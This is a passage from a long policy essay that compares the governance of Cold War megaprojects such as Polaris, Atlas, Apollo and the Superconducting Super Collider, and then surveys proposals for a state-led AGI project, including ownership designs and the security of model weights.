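Planners gave a test that would probably take six weeks, but might take four or fourteen, an expected time of seven. They then added up the expected times along every chain of steps that had to happen in order. The longest chain, called the critical path, set the finishing date, so a delay there delayed the whole project, while a short delay elsewhere might not. *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*, the paper that introduced PERT, presents it as a way to measure progress, check schedules and predict the effect of changes.

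In January 1960, ten months before the first patrol, *SP Plus PERT Gave Polaris Its Spurt* (1960), an article in the Navy's magazine *All Hands*, was already crediting PERT with the program's speed. Sapolsky found that the technique served as much to protect the program from outsiders as to manage it. In a passage quoted by Laufer (2014), he wrote that it "mattered not whether the parts of the system functioned or even existed", as long as people believed in them for a time. That belief brought Raborn's office money and priority, and kept comptrollers and auditors away. Laufer also quotes the management scholars Davies and Hobday, who say that nobody used PERT to build Polaris. They credit good leadership and a shared commitment to the job.

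Groves and Raborn both gained unusual freedom by keeping auditors out, Groves through secrecy and Raborn by showing them charts. But Raborn's freedom depended on people who could have changed their minds, and he had to deliver a missile that worked. He also had good timing. Lenfle and Loch (2017), in *Has Megaproject management lost its way?*, point out that managers of the Manhattan Project, Polaris and Apollo faced fewer competing interests than their successors because the projects served "national priorities".

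### Rival missiles, and the coordination of Atlas

Other programs began with less discipline. In the mid-1950s the Air Force was developing Thor and the Army was developing Jupiter, two missiles with the same range of about 1,500 nautical miles and nearly the same engine. In November 1956 Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson ruled that the Air Force would operate all land-based missiles of this range, while the Navy kept those based on ships. Wilson let both programs continue, though a commander would have cancelled one, and after Sputnik the government put both missiles into production. The Air Force sent 60 Thors to Britain and 45 Jupiters to Italy and Turkey, and withdrew them all by 1963.

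Some duplication was deliberate. The Air Force started Titan in case Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, failed, much as Groves had built several factories as insurance. But Thor and Jupiter both survived because no one was willing to tell a service that it had lost. The same thing happened with the Soviet moon rockets.

Even the size of the missile force came out of bargaining. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in 1961, was known for imposing calculation on the services. According to the journalist David Halberstam, McNamara agreed with White House advisers that about 450 Minuteman missiles would be enough. When President Kennedy asked why he was requesting 950, McNamara answered that this was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". The eventual force was 1,000. Halberstam heard the story secondhand, but it fits the Air Force's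 requests for higher numbers at the time.

Inside a program, though, an office could have something close to command. Atlas is the best example. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *People Create High Velocity Outcomes*, a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann concluded in 1954 that hydrogen warheads would soon be light and powerful enough for a long-range missile. A more powerful warhead could land farther from its target and still destroy it, so the Air Force relaxed the required accuracy from 1,500 feet to two or three nautical miles. A lighter warhead also needed less thrust, which let engineers cut the planned rocket from five engines to three and nearly halve its weight.

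Systems engineering is the work of tracing how a change in one part affects all the others. Convair, which was building the missile's body, expected to do this work, but the Air Force hired a new firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, to do it under General Bernard Schriever. In *Rescuing Prometheus* (1998), Thomas Hughes counts 17 principal contractors and about 200 subcontractors on the project. Ramo-Wooldridge set the specifications where one company's parts met another's. Schriever got permission to report through a single committee instead of seeking approval from dozens of offices.

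This is Mumford's machine in the literal sense, a combination of parts that someone is responsible for fitting together. But other companies complained that Ramo-Wooldridge was learning their secrets, a House committee took up the complaint, and in 1960 the Air Force moved much of the work to a new nonprofit corporation. The historian Stephen Johnson calls the industry that these methods produced both innovative and bureaucratic. He also found that managers in several programs had learned to spend more to ensure success, because failures cost even more.

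McNamara later extended central planning across the whole Pentagon with a new budgeting system. *Processes of Weapons Systems Innovation* (Lofgren, 2018) describes how Herbert Roback, a congressional staff member, asked Schriever whether the new procedures were suppressing ideas for weapons. Schriever said he wouldn't put it that way and avoided answering. Roback evidently thought there could be too much command, and he was able to raise this with a famous general at a public hearing.

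### Why missiles became more accurate

The Atlas missile could miss its target by nearly two nautical miles, while the MX missile of the 1980s would usually land within about 400 feet. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who interviewed many of the people involved, disputed that accuracy improved simply because engineers kept refining their instruments.

The first operational Atlas relied partly on radio commands from the ground, but later versions and the MX steered by inertial guidance alone. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measured changes in the missile's motion, and a computer used them to work out its position without any outside signal. Airliners used the same technology, but once they could cross an ocean with an error of about one nautical mile per hour of flight, airlines wanted cheaper and more reliable equipment, which manufacturers supplied. Inertial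 guidance therefore became more accurate because some customers wanted accuracy, not as an automatic result of technical progress.

The Air Force wanted a precise missile because it could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, which submarines could not yet do. The Navy's Special Projects Office resisted demands for high accuracy for years. Its weapon was meant to survive an attack and threaten cities in return, and greater precision would have complicated the program and risked a dispute with the Air Force. The Navy changed course in the 1970s, when civilian officials wanted more options for limited nuclear war. Its Trident II missile was eventually almost as accurate as the MX.

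MacKenzie thought a technical trend can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Laboratories promise better gyroscopes because they expect their rivals to build them, officials pay because they expect the enemy to have them, and the improvement then looks inevitable. His account explains well how people can produce the effect of a machine with nobody in command. It also shows where they could have stopped, because the Navy did stop for more than a decade and still had a weapon it trusted.

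### The production line that needs a contract

The political scientist James Kurth studied which companies got contracts and argued, in articles published in 1972 and 1973, that the government treats a large aerospace production line as a national resource and will not let it close. So when one contract is about to run out, the company receives another, usually for a similar weapon. Kurth called this the follow-on imperative. It resembles the reverse adaptation that Winner described, since officials find a need to suit a factory they already have.

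Kurth's idea has the great merit of being testable, and the cases after 1973 test it better than those he already knew about.

| Company and plant | Work running out | What came next | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Dynamics, Fort Worth | B-58 bomber, 1962 | F-111, contract in 1962 | Yes |
| Lockheed, Georgia | C-141 transport, 1968 | C-5 transport, contract in 1965 | Yes |
| Republic, Long Island | F-105 fighter, mid-1960s | No new aircraft until the A-10 in 1973, under a new owner | No |
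| General Dynamics, Fort Worth | F-111, 1976 | F-16, contract in 1975 | Yes |
| Rockwell, California | B-1 bomber prototypes, late 1970s | President Carter cancelled production in 1977; President Reagan revived it in 1981 | Only after a gap |
| Grumman, Long Island | F-14 fighter, 1992 | No new aircraft; Northrop bought the company in 1994 | No |

The theory did fairly well during the Cold War and badly after it. Even its successes are ambiguous, because the company that has just built a large transport is often the best qualified to build the next one, and General Dynamics won the F-16 contract after its prototype flew against a competitor's. The F-111 contract looks more suspicious, because McNamara overruled the services' evaluators, who preferred Boeing's design. He said the General Dynamics version could serve both the Air Force and the Navy with fewer changes. Eugene Gholz found an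 earlier case that fits the theory poorly. Curtiss-Wright, one of the largest contractors of the Second World War, lost its last chance at a jet fighter in 1948 and stopped making aircraft.

A fairer version of the theory is that the government protects some capacity, and that politics decides whose. Regulation's *Defense Monopoly* says that when budgets fell after Korea and Vietnam, the government closed its own arsenals and shipyards to keep money for private contractors. In the 1990s, according to a former Pentagon official whom the Cato Institute cites, public depots and laboratories instead shrank less than private industry because they had supporters in Congress and the military services. A column reposted on Hot Air as *Trump, Ike, and the myth of the military-industrial complex* (2020) quotes a count of 107 major defense firms at the end of the Cold War and five by the end of the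 1990s. The columnist takes this as proof that the complex was weak. The count doesn't quite prove that, because most of the firms merged and a production line can survive under a new name.

Governments now sometimes pay openly for capacity they may not use. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Warm-Base Turn* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has asked for about $70.5 billion for missiles in fiscal 2027, up from $24.4 billion the year before. Factories could not build that many missiles in a year, so much of the money would stay available for several years to assure companies that orders will keep coming. Officials are now offering as policy the follow-on imperative that Kurth inferred from the timing of contracts.

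### Do local contracts change votes?

A common explanation for why Congress funds costly weapons is that contractors spread the work over as many congressional districts as possible, so that legislators will support the weapons for the sake of jobs at home. Political scientists test this by comparing legislators who have similar general opinions but different amounts of military spending in their districts or states. If contracts influence votes, legislators with more spending at home should be more likely to support the weapons.

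Most early studies found that local economic benefit had little effect on how members of Congress voted on weapons. Robert Bernstein and William Anthony examined Senate votes on missile defense between 1968 and 1970 and found that a senator's ideology mattered much more. James Lindsay reached a similar conclusion in 1990 about votes on nuclear weapons. Conservatives tended to support these systems whether or not their voters built them, and liberals tended to oppose them.

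Later work found a clearer effect in particular places. In *The American Warfare State* (2014), Rebecca Thorpe measured how much a district's economy depended on defense, not just how many dollars it received. Members from places with a defense plant and few other large employers supported higher military spending even when their party or ideology inclined them against it. A big city can receive more money but depend on it less. This reconciles much of the evidence, because an average over all districts would hide a strong effect in a few.

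The studies share two weaknesses. First, a hawkish district may both attract a base and elect a hawkish member, so the base need not have changed anyone's mind. Second, floor votes come late, and the members who care most about a shipyard can protect it earlier if they join the committee that writes the bill. Contracts probably sway some members and help decide where the work goes, but the evidence does not show that they determine how much the country spends.

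### Did the spending only ever grow?

The claim that the military-industrial complex grows whatever happens abroad is common. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Good Old Days* asserts that the American military budget would not fall "by a nickel" if Quakers took over Iran, North Korea and even China tomorrow. The figures below, rounded from the White House budget office's historical tables, show military spending as a share of national output.

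| Fiscal year | Situation | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | After demobilization | 3.5% |
| 1953 | Korean War | About 14% |
| 1961 | Eisenhower's farewell | About 9% |
| 1968 | Height of the Vietnam War | About 9% |
| 1979 | After Vietnam | Under 5% |
| 1986 | Reagan's buildup | About 6% |
| 1999 | After the Cold War | About 3% |
| 2010 | Wars in Iraq and Afghanistan | Nearly 5% |
| 2024 | Support for Ukraine, rivalry with China | About 3% |

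Military spending, adjusted for inflation, fell by roughly a third in each of the two large declines, after Vietnam and at the end of the Cold War, so its share of the economy did not fall just because the economy grew. An organization that expands for its own sake would not have let this happen twice. The timing again supports Mumford's other claim, that the threat of war holds the parts together.

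Still, spending never returned to its level before the Korean War. CSBA's *The US Defense Industrial Base* describes a permanent defense industry as more or less unavoidable once the United States had decided to contain Soviet power and North Korea had invaded the South. That explains why the industry appeared but not why so much of it outlasted the Soviet Union. Logan and Friedman (2012) argue that the country is so rich and safe that taxpayers hardly notice the cost of a bad defense policy, so they buy defense the way rich people shop. On this view, nobody has to force them to pay. Rising prices also keep budgets up without adding weapons. Reilly, in *The Political Economy of Rising Defense Costs*, reports that defense prices outpaced general inflation by a factor of 1.3 between 1947 and 2020.

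*Atomic Audit* (1998), a Brookings study edited by Stephen Schwartz, estimated that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion (in 1996 dollars) on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, or 29 percent of its military spending. Only around 7 percent of the nuclear money went on making the bombs. More than half paid for the aircraft, missiles and submarines to deliver them, which the services competed over.

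### When bargaining restrains and when it doesn't

These programs were bargained over, which refutes Mumford's picture of orders that pass down unaltered. Raborn had to win over his own service, Wilson could not choose between two missiles, and McNamara asked for twice as many missiles as he thought necessary. But each case ended with more weapons. If nobody can refuse anyone else, the easiest deal is to give everyone what they want, and a coalition can then grow as fast as any ruler would want.

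Deals of this kind need plenty of money. In 1949 the budget was tight, and the Navy feared losing funds to the Air Force's B-36 bomber. Senior admirals told Congress that the bomber was vulnerable and that the planned attacks on Soviet cities were militarily and morally wrong. A decade later the Air Force predicted a large Soviet lead in missiles. Army and Navy intelligence expected far fewer Soviet missiles and was closer to the truth. Both services had selfish reasons to object, but their objections gave outsiders information that a united military would have kept to itself. *Security Lessons from the Cold War* (Sapolsky, Gholz and Kaufman, 1999) credits the institutions of this period with letting the United States prevail "without sacrificing its way of life".

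The atomic industry had no such rivals. *Life and death after Trinity*, Adams's 1984 review of three books on nuclear power and weapons, describes a closed "atomic triangle" of companies, federal agencies and Congress. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, relied on the companies' own data about reactor safety, and hid evidence that reactors were less safe than it claimed. In 1977 Alvin Weinberg, a former head of the Oak Ridge laboratory, asked the public to accept a "nuclear priesthood", a phrase close to Mumford's own, though Weinberg meant it as a recommendation.

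The joint committee of Congress had the legal right to information that Truman had lacked in 1943. Its members were well informed, but they wanted what the commission and the companies wanted, and for years they used their position mainly to help the industry grow. Adams thinks this triangle of committee, commission and companies weakened when economists, environmentalists and engineers who had left the nuclear companies began to check its claims in public. Congress voted to break up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee three years later.

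## If Apollo was a self-perpetuating machine, why was it cancelled?

The Atomic Energy Commission lasted almost three decades before Congress broke it up. Project Apollo, the American program to land people on the moon, was much shorter. President Kennedy announced it in May 1961, its budget was falling by 1967, and the last crew came home in December 1972. Mumford regarded the moon rocket as the purest of the modern pyramids, so Apollo's early end is awkward for his theory.

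In the picture caption *Space Rockets as Power Symbols*, Mumford called the rocket "the climactic expression of the power system" because it used science and technology to the utmost for a tiny result, a hurried look at a barren satellite. In *Encapsulated Man*, Mumford (1970) completed the rocket's likeness to a royal tomb by describing the astronaut in his suit as a "faceless ambulatory mummy". He thought that a megamachine would eventually confine everyone in much the same way. He conceded one unplanned benefit, which was that the television pictures of the earth drew a loving response from many people who had expected technology to replace nature with something better.

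In 1967 Mumford quoted the archaeologist Henri Frankfort, who reported that graves in a provincial Egyptian cemetery were poorest while the pyramids were being built, because the royal residence had drained the country of talent. Mumford expected future historians to say exactly the same about countries that sent people into space. American incomes rose quickly in the 1960s, so the parallel fails if taken literally.

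### What Apollo took

Kennedy chose the moon because it was a race the United States could win. After the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit in April 1961, Kennedy and Vice President Lyndon Johnson asked Wernher von Braun which space project would beat the Soviets. An essay in The New Atlantis recounts that von Braun gave the Americans a "sporting chance" of getting around the moon first but an "excellent chance" of being first to land. This is good evidence for Mumford's claim that the builders valued the product beyond its use. Kennedy wanted a contest, and might well have chosen a space station if it had offered better odds.

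NASA told Congress in 1973 that Apollo had cost $25.4 billion. Officials who tried to settle the figure found discrepancies of 15 to 20 percent, according to Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo*. The paper puts the cost at $25.8 billion, or $28 billion with the earlier Gemini flights and the robotic probes that scouted the moon. At its peak, Apollo took about 0.4 percent of national output, the same share as the Manhattan Project, according to the Congressional Research Service. NASA as a whole took 4.4 percent of federal spending in 1966, so Mumford exaggerated the program's share more than twentyfold when he wrote that it commanded "all the resources of the state" (quoted in Kauffman, *Reflections on the Moon*, 2026).

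American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, while its contractors' workforce grew from 36,500 to 376,700 in 1965. Together, NASA and its contractors employed over 400,000 people, more than three times the Manhattan Project's peak workforce.

### Webb's coalition

James Webb, who ran NASA from 1961 to 1968, had been Truman's budget director and understood Congress. He reportedly almost doubled his engineers' cost estimate before passing it on. American Spacecraft credits him with "a seamless web of political liaisons" that kept NASA funded. Johnson wanted the space program to help industrialize the South, and NASA put its new facilities in Texas, Alabama, Mississippi and Florida.

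Most of the money went to companies. For the Saturn V moon rocket alone, American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* lists Boeing for the first stage, North American Aviation for the second, Douglas for the third, Rocketdyne for the engines and IBM for the instruments, as well as more than 250 subcontractors. NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* says Webb often called the technology daunting but within grasp, and thought management was the harder problem.

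NASA borrowed its approach to managing Apollo from the Air Force. George Mueller, who took over human spaceflight in 1963, brought in General Samuel Phillips, who had managed the Minuteman missile. Phillips's office controlled cost, schedule and design changes across all the centers. Mueller also insisted that the first Saturn V fly with all three stages working, although von Braun's team wanted to test one stage at a time. The rocket flew successfully in November 1967.

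Central command was fairly strong, but subordinates could still change the plan. In 1961 most of NASA's leaders expected to land the whole spacecraft on the moon. John Houbolt, an engineer at the Langley center in Virginia, wanted to leave the main ship in lunar orbit and send down a small lander, which would need far less fuel. After failing to persuade his superiors, he bypassed them and wrote to NASA's associate administrator. NASA adopted the scheme in July 1962. The spacesuit, which reminded Mumford of a mummy, also depended on particular people. The maker of Playtex bras and girdles won the contract over military contractors, and its seamstresses sewed 21 layers to a tolerance of a sixty-fourth of an inch. When NASA asked for engineering drawings, the company had none because the seamstresses worked from patterns.

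Apollo did not fit Mumford's idea of closed knowledge either. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. Senators then learned that Phillips had written a harsh report on North American Aviation more than a year earlier and that NASA had not told them about it. They questioned Webb in public, as no legislator had been able to question Groves, and Webb's standing in Congress never fully recovered.

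### How it ended

Kennedy had doubts early. In November 1962, in a meeting he secretly recorded, he told Webb "I'm not that interested in space" and said that beating the Soviets to the moon had to come first, since otherwise the spending made no sense. By September 1963 he worried that the program would bring him few votes. On September 20 he proposed at the United Nations that the two countries go to the moon together. Moscow did not accept, and Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent. Kennedy's assassination that November probably protected Apollo for a while, because Johnson could present the landing as a promise to a dead president.

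The figures below come from the White House budget office's historical tables. At the time, the fiscal year ended on June 30, so the first landing, in July 1969, falls in fiscal 1970.

| Fiscal year | NASA spending | Share of federal spending | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | $0.7 billion | 0.8% | Kennedy sets the goal |
| 1964 | $4.2 billion | 3.5% | Kennedy offers a joint mission |
| 1966 | $5.9 billion | 4.4% | Spending peaks |
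| 1969 | $4.3 billion | 2.3% | Webb stops further Saturn V production |
| 1970 | $3.8 billion | 1.9% | First landing; first mission cancelled |
| 1972 | $3.4 billion | 1.5% | Nixon approves the Shuttle |
| 1973 | $3.3 billion | 1.3% | Last landing |

By 1967 the Vietnam War and Johnson's social programs were competing for the same money, and Congress cut deeply into Apollo Applications, NASA's plan for using the moon hardware on later missions. In June 1968 Congress made Johnson accept $6 billion in spending cuts in return for a tax increase. In August NASA administrator James Webb ended Saturn V production at fifteen rockets. This was probably the decisive step, because it limited the number of moon missions eleven months before the first landing.

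NASA tried to start a new program after the moon landing. According to Utne Reader's *Ancient Astronauts and Forgotten Dreams*, less than two weeks later von Braun urged a presidential task group to plan a moon base, space stations and a nuclear-powered trip to Mars. Vice President Spiro Agnew, who chaired the group, called for a landing on Mars, and The Nation's *What Price Moondust?* reported that Webb's successor, Thomas Paine, approved.

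Critics expected Apollo to lead to further missions. The Nation's *July 20, 1969*, a reprinted editorial, warned that going to the moon would seem cheap compared with going on to the planets. In *The great space folly*, de Bono (1969) compared Apollo to the useless towers that rich Englishmen once built on their estates, and wrote that its high cost was nothing compared with the open-ended commitment it began, since there would always be somewhere else to go after Mars. These predictions were wrong, and they are close to the ones that follow from Mumford's theory.

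President Nixon said in March 1970 that space would have to compete with other national priorities, and he set no date for a crewed mission to Mars. NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, had already cancelled Apollo 20 in January so that its rocket could launch Skylab, a space station. In September Paine cancelled two more missions. Cancelling them saved only about $40 million in the first year, because the rockets had already been built, and the two unused Saturn Vs became museum exhibits. Of ten planned landings, NASA achieved six, failed at one (Apollo 13) and cancelled three.

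In 1971 Nixon's staff considered cancelling the last two flights as well. Caspar Weinberger, the deputy budget director, objected that this would confirm a growing belief that the country's best years were behind it, and Nixon agreed. In January 1972 Nixon approved the Space Shuttle, a mostly reusable spacecraft that could reach only low Earth orbit. His advisers were well aware that it would support aerospace jobs in California in an election year.

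### A program without a majority

Polls rarely found a majority of Americans willing to pay for Apollo. In May 1961 Gallup asked whether the country should spend $40 billion to send a man to the moon, and 58 percent said no. The space historian Roger Launius, who compiled the polls of the period, found only one in which more than half thought Apollo was worth its cost, with 53 percent in July 1969. That summer, 53 percent opposed a program to land people on Mars and 39 percent favored one.

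Some opponents objected to more than the money. Andrews (2023) recalls that a crowd of fifty thousand at a music festival in Harlem jeered when the organizers announced the landing, and that feminists, environmentalists and peace campaigners often disliked what the program stood for. The historian Matthew Tribbe argues that such attitudes did much to end the space age, as the culture of the 1960s turned away from the rationalism that had produced Apollo. Maciag (2015), in *Splashing Down with Modernity*, a review of Tribbe's book, calls the same change a decline in America's faith in "techno-rationality".

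This explains the mood of the 1970s better than it explains the cuts. Gallup's respondents already opposed the expense in 1961, before the counterculture existed, yet Congress kept funding Apollo for years. Public opinion mattered mainly because politicians who wanted to cut NASA's budget knew that few voters would punish them for it.

### Why no second pyramid followed

The physicist Kurt Mendelssohn's theory of the Egyptian pyramids helps to show what a self-perpetuating program would have looked like. In *A Scientist Looks at the Pyramids* (1971), he pointed out that a pyramid needs the most labor in its first few years, when the layers are broad and workers can reach them from every side. As it rises, it needs fewer workers. By then tens of thousands of families depended on the state for food, so the state had to begin the next pyramid while it was finishing the current one, whether or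 not a pharaoh was ready for a tomb. Mendelssohn thought this explained why Egypt has more great pyramids than pharaohs to put in them. The theory is speculative, and most Egyptologists think that one king, Seneferu, built several.

Apollo's workforce followed the same curve. It peaked in 1965, when NASA's contractors were building factories, test stands and rockets, and by the first landing they had lost roughly half of those employees. The budget therefore fell partly because construction was finished, as would be normal for any such project. But a program that worked as Mendelssohn described would have needed its next great project by about 1966, and Johnson and Congress passed up several chances to order one.

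Mendelssohn also noticed that the Egyptians stopped building enormous pyramids. They put up five in less than a century, and then one with only a tenth of the volume of its predecessor. He thought the work had achieved its real purpose, which was to create an organized state, and that the state's rulers could now turn a disciplined labor force to more rewarding tasks. If he was right, even the original megamachine could give up its monumental project and keep its organization, which is roughly what happened to NASA.

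Historians usually give several reasons for Apollo's end. The London Review of Books' *Reaching for the Moon* says that Nixon cut the program short because of its cost. Cost was important, but the decision to cut the Saturn V came in 1968, under Johnson and before the landing, so it can't have been a response to success or to victory in the space race. Competition for money from Vietnam and the social programs can explain it, as can the law that forced Johnson to save $6 billion.

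Apollo's success mattered more for what came next. Kennedy had set a goal that anyone could check. American Spacecraft's *A Meaning for Apollo* reports that once Apollo 11 was safely back, Mission Control put his words on its big screen, followed by "TASK ACCOMPLISHED, July 1969." The Soviet Union, whose N1 rocket had failed again that month, denied that it had ever been racing. NASA therefore had to propose a Mars program with no rival to beat and no promise left to keep. Like the nuclear stockpile after the Cold War, the space program shrank once the rivalry behind it had faded.

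Nobody reversed the cuts because Apollo lacked a strong constituency. The few lunar scientists wanted more landings, but many other scientists thought robots were a better use of the money. The armed services had no military use for the moon. The companies and the southern legislators had a great deal at stake, but they wanted contracts and jobs, which another project could supply just as well. NASA's *Managing America to the Moon* treats Apollo's makers as a coalition that came together "for a relatively brief period of time". Its members had joined for different reasons, and by 1970 hardly any of those reasons required another trip to the moon.

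### What outlived the moon landings

NASA shrank after Apollo, but most of it survived. It closed only one major center, an electronics laboratory in Massachusetts, in 1970. The southern centers stayed open. North American Rockwell, which had built the Apollo spacecraft, won the contract to build the Shuttle, much as Kurth's follow-on imperative would predict.

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. NASA had talked of about fifty flights a year but never managed more than nine. The Space Review's *Costs of US piloted programs* puts the Shuttle's cost at $200 billion over forty years, compared with $100 billion over ten years for Apollo, both in 2010 dollars. The Shuttle had no race to win and no deadline, yet it cost twice as much as Apollo in total. Its lower annual cost made it easier for Congress to tolerate.

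Hughes's technological momentum fits this institution much better than the rocket, because the momentum lay in the centers, skills and contracts, which officials could direct toward a different product. The New Atlantis argues that once the urgency had passed, NASA became a white-collar jobs program in which employment often counted for more than progress in space. Its main example is the Marshall center in Alabama, which had not successfully designed a rocket since the 1970s, though its legislators kept securing new rocket projects for it. The essay is a polemic for private spaceflight and passes over the Hubble telescope and other successes of these years, but later events mostly support its account of the rockets.

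In 2010 President Obama tried to cancel Constellation, a program to return to the moon with new rockets called Ares. Congress agreed to drop Ares but ordered NASA to build another large rocket, the Space Launch System, and to use existing contracts, staff and Shuttle parts where practicable. The rocket uses Shuttle engines and longer versions of the Shuttle's boosters. Congress wanted it ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022. NASA's inspector general estimated that each of the first four flights would cost $4.1 billion, including the crew capsule and ground operations.

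The rocket is now part of Artemis, the current program to land people on the moon. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed retiring the rocket and its capsule after the third mission. Congress responded that July with $4.1 billion toward rockets for the fourth and fifth missions. It did less to protect employees, and about a fifth of NASA's staff left that year. In 1970 officials had done the reverse, stopping the Apollo rocket but keeping most of the organization.

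Artemis II took four astronauts around the moon in April 2026. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) projects that Artemis will have spent about $105 billion by its first landing, compared with roughly $290 billion for Apollo, both in 2025 dollars. The Planetary Society's *Artemis vs. Apollo* gives 2028 as the expected year of that landing. Apollo landed people on the moon a little over eight years after Kennedy's speech. By late 2026, no one had managed to stop Artemis, although it was almost nine years old and had not landed anyone.

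### The collider that Congress stopped halfway

Apollo may have been easy to stop because it had succeeded. The Superconducting Super Collider is a useful second case because Congress cancelled it long before it could produce a result. It was to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator, a ring of magnets in a 54-mile tunnel under Texas where physicists would collide protons to look for new particles. President Reagan approved it in 1987, at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. By 1993 the estimate had risen to about $11 billion, and foreign governments had contributed almost none of the money the US government had hoped for.

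In October 1993 the House of Representatives voted by almost two to one against continuing the Superconducting Super Collider, and the Senate gave up trying to save it. The government had by then spent about $2 billion and dug more than 14 miles of tunnel, which shows that money already spent isn't always enough to keep a project going.

The collider's political support had been weak for years. While twenty-five states were competing for the site, their legislators had reason to support the project. Most of them lost that reason when the government chose Texas in 1988. The collapse of the Soviet Union then removed national prestige as an argument for building it. Many physicists in other fields also thought the collider would take money from their own work, and some told Congress so.

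On June 23, 1993, the House voted 216 to 215 to keep NASA's space station. The next day it voted 280 to 150 against the Superconducting Super Collider. The station had also gone far over budget and many scientists doubted its value, so neither waste nor scientific merit explains the difference very well. But the station had contractors in many states, the backing of established NASA centers and agreements with foreign partners, while the collider was based at a new laboratory in one state.

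That laboratory closed and, unlike NASA's centers, got no replacement project. The skills survived, as they had after Apollo, but the physicists scattered, many of them abroad to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, where researchers found the Higgs boson in 2012.

### When legislators can stop

Apollo and the collider shared three features that the wartime bomb project lacked. Both appeared openly in the annual budget, so opponents could see the cost and propose other uses for the money. Both had lost the rival that made them seem urgent. And neither produced anything that a powerful customer needed. No government department needed a seventh moon landing, whereas the Navy needed its Polaris missiles to deter the Soviet Union for as long as that country existed.

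These conditions made cancellation possible, but its difficulty depended partly on how the project's supporters were treated. Nixon could end the moon landings because he gave NASA and its contractors the Shuttle. Congress could cancel the collider without offering a replacement because most of the people who lost out lived in one state. The Space Launch System has survived two presidents because its supporters are spread across several states and have not seen a substitute they like as much. If this is right, a government that wants to be able to stop a large project should avoid spreading the work around to win political support, even though that is often the easiest way to get the project approved. It could instead plan what the staff will do after the project ends.

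A program is also easier to end if the government buys its product in separate lots. Webb could stop production by declining to order a sixteenth rocket, without cancelling Apollo or calling it a failure. At the time, the country was looking forward to the flights of the first fifteen.

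## What state-led AGI projects have been proposed, and what exists?

A state-led AGI project is a program in which a government directs the building of AGI rather than only funding or regulating it. As of December 2026, no government had announced one. Private companies build nearly all frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems of their time. But several writers have forecast or proposed a state project, often with the Manhattan Project in mind. The Trump administration has also compared a much more modest program of its own to the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

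### Two starting points from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a state-led AGI project in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024. He expected the American government to have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because officials would come to see advanced AI as a military technology they could not leave to start-ups. He thought the leading laboratories would agree, more or less voluntarily, to join a venture with the government and the big cloud-computing firms, instead of being seized outright. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity.

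That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon to give its highest priority rating to their supplies. The Manhattan Project also had a high priority, but the government owned its factories, and the commission did not propose government ownership of the data centers. Its plan is closer to ordinary defense contracting than its name suggests. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

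### Who would own, command, pay and join

Proposals differ mainly in how much they leave to companies and foreign governments. Many are vague about ownership, so the table gives the simplest reading of each design.

| Design | Who would own the models | Who would command | Who would pay | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret national project | The government | The president, through a defense or energy agency | Taxpayers, partly through hidden budgets | People with security clearances |
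| Public-private partnership | The companies, or a joint venture with the government | Officials set the goal and company managers run the work | Taxpayers and investors | Mostly domestic companies |
| Allied project | A joint body of governments and companies | The leading state, with its partners | Member governments and companies | Allies and their companies |
| International laboratory | The laboratory, for its members | A council of member states | Member states | Any state that accepts the rules, including rivals |

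Aschenbrenner's project falls between a secret national project and a public-private partnership, because companies would supply the staff and machines while the security services would mostly control it. The commission's plan is a public-private partnership.

Advocates of an international laboratory often cite CERN, the physics center near Geneva. Each member state has one vote on its council and pays roughly according to its national income. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter version, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only place in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Their plan depends on banning everyone else, because otherwise the consortium would be one more competitor in the race.

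Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. He thinks it could be more legitimate, secure and peaceful, and harder to misuse, than a project run by one state or technology giant. Members would start with a pilot and increase their investment according to the results. They would later bring in the remaining projects and finally negotiate with adversaries. Countries would join to get advanced AI chips, which are scarce and come from very few suppliers.

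Belfield also argues from cost. He estimates that by 2030 a single training run, the long computation that creates a model, could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4. It would take tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, and the total investment would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Only the richest companies and states could then take part. He admits that his proposals would make much less sense if costs stopped rising this way. So far, the largest companies have not needed a government partner to pay for their frontier models.

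### The case for putting it all in one place

Security is the most concrete argument for centralizing. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and a spy who copies them has the model. The RAND Corporation grades the protection of weights on five levels, and according to Belfield no company had reached level three in 2024. That level would probably stop a criminal gang or a disloyal employee, but not a major intelligence service. A government could vet the staff of a single site and guard it properly. But it would also gather everything worth stealing in one place, and the Manhattan Project's guards did not stop Fuchs. Belfield's proposals for regulation include having intelligence agencies help companies protect their weights, which would give some of the benefit without a merger.

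A merged project could also have a longer lead over foreign rivals, and Aschenbrenner hoped to use part of that lead to make the system safe. If three companies have equal numbers of chips and a national project combines them, it can use three times as much computing power in one training run as any of the companies could alone. Belfield's figures give a 10,000-fold increase in computing power between GPT-4's release in 2023 and 2030, or a little under fourfold a year, so tripling it would add roughly ten months to the lead. The project would get this gain only once, and would lose some of it while the three rival companies learned to work together.

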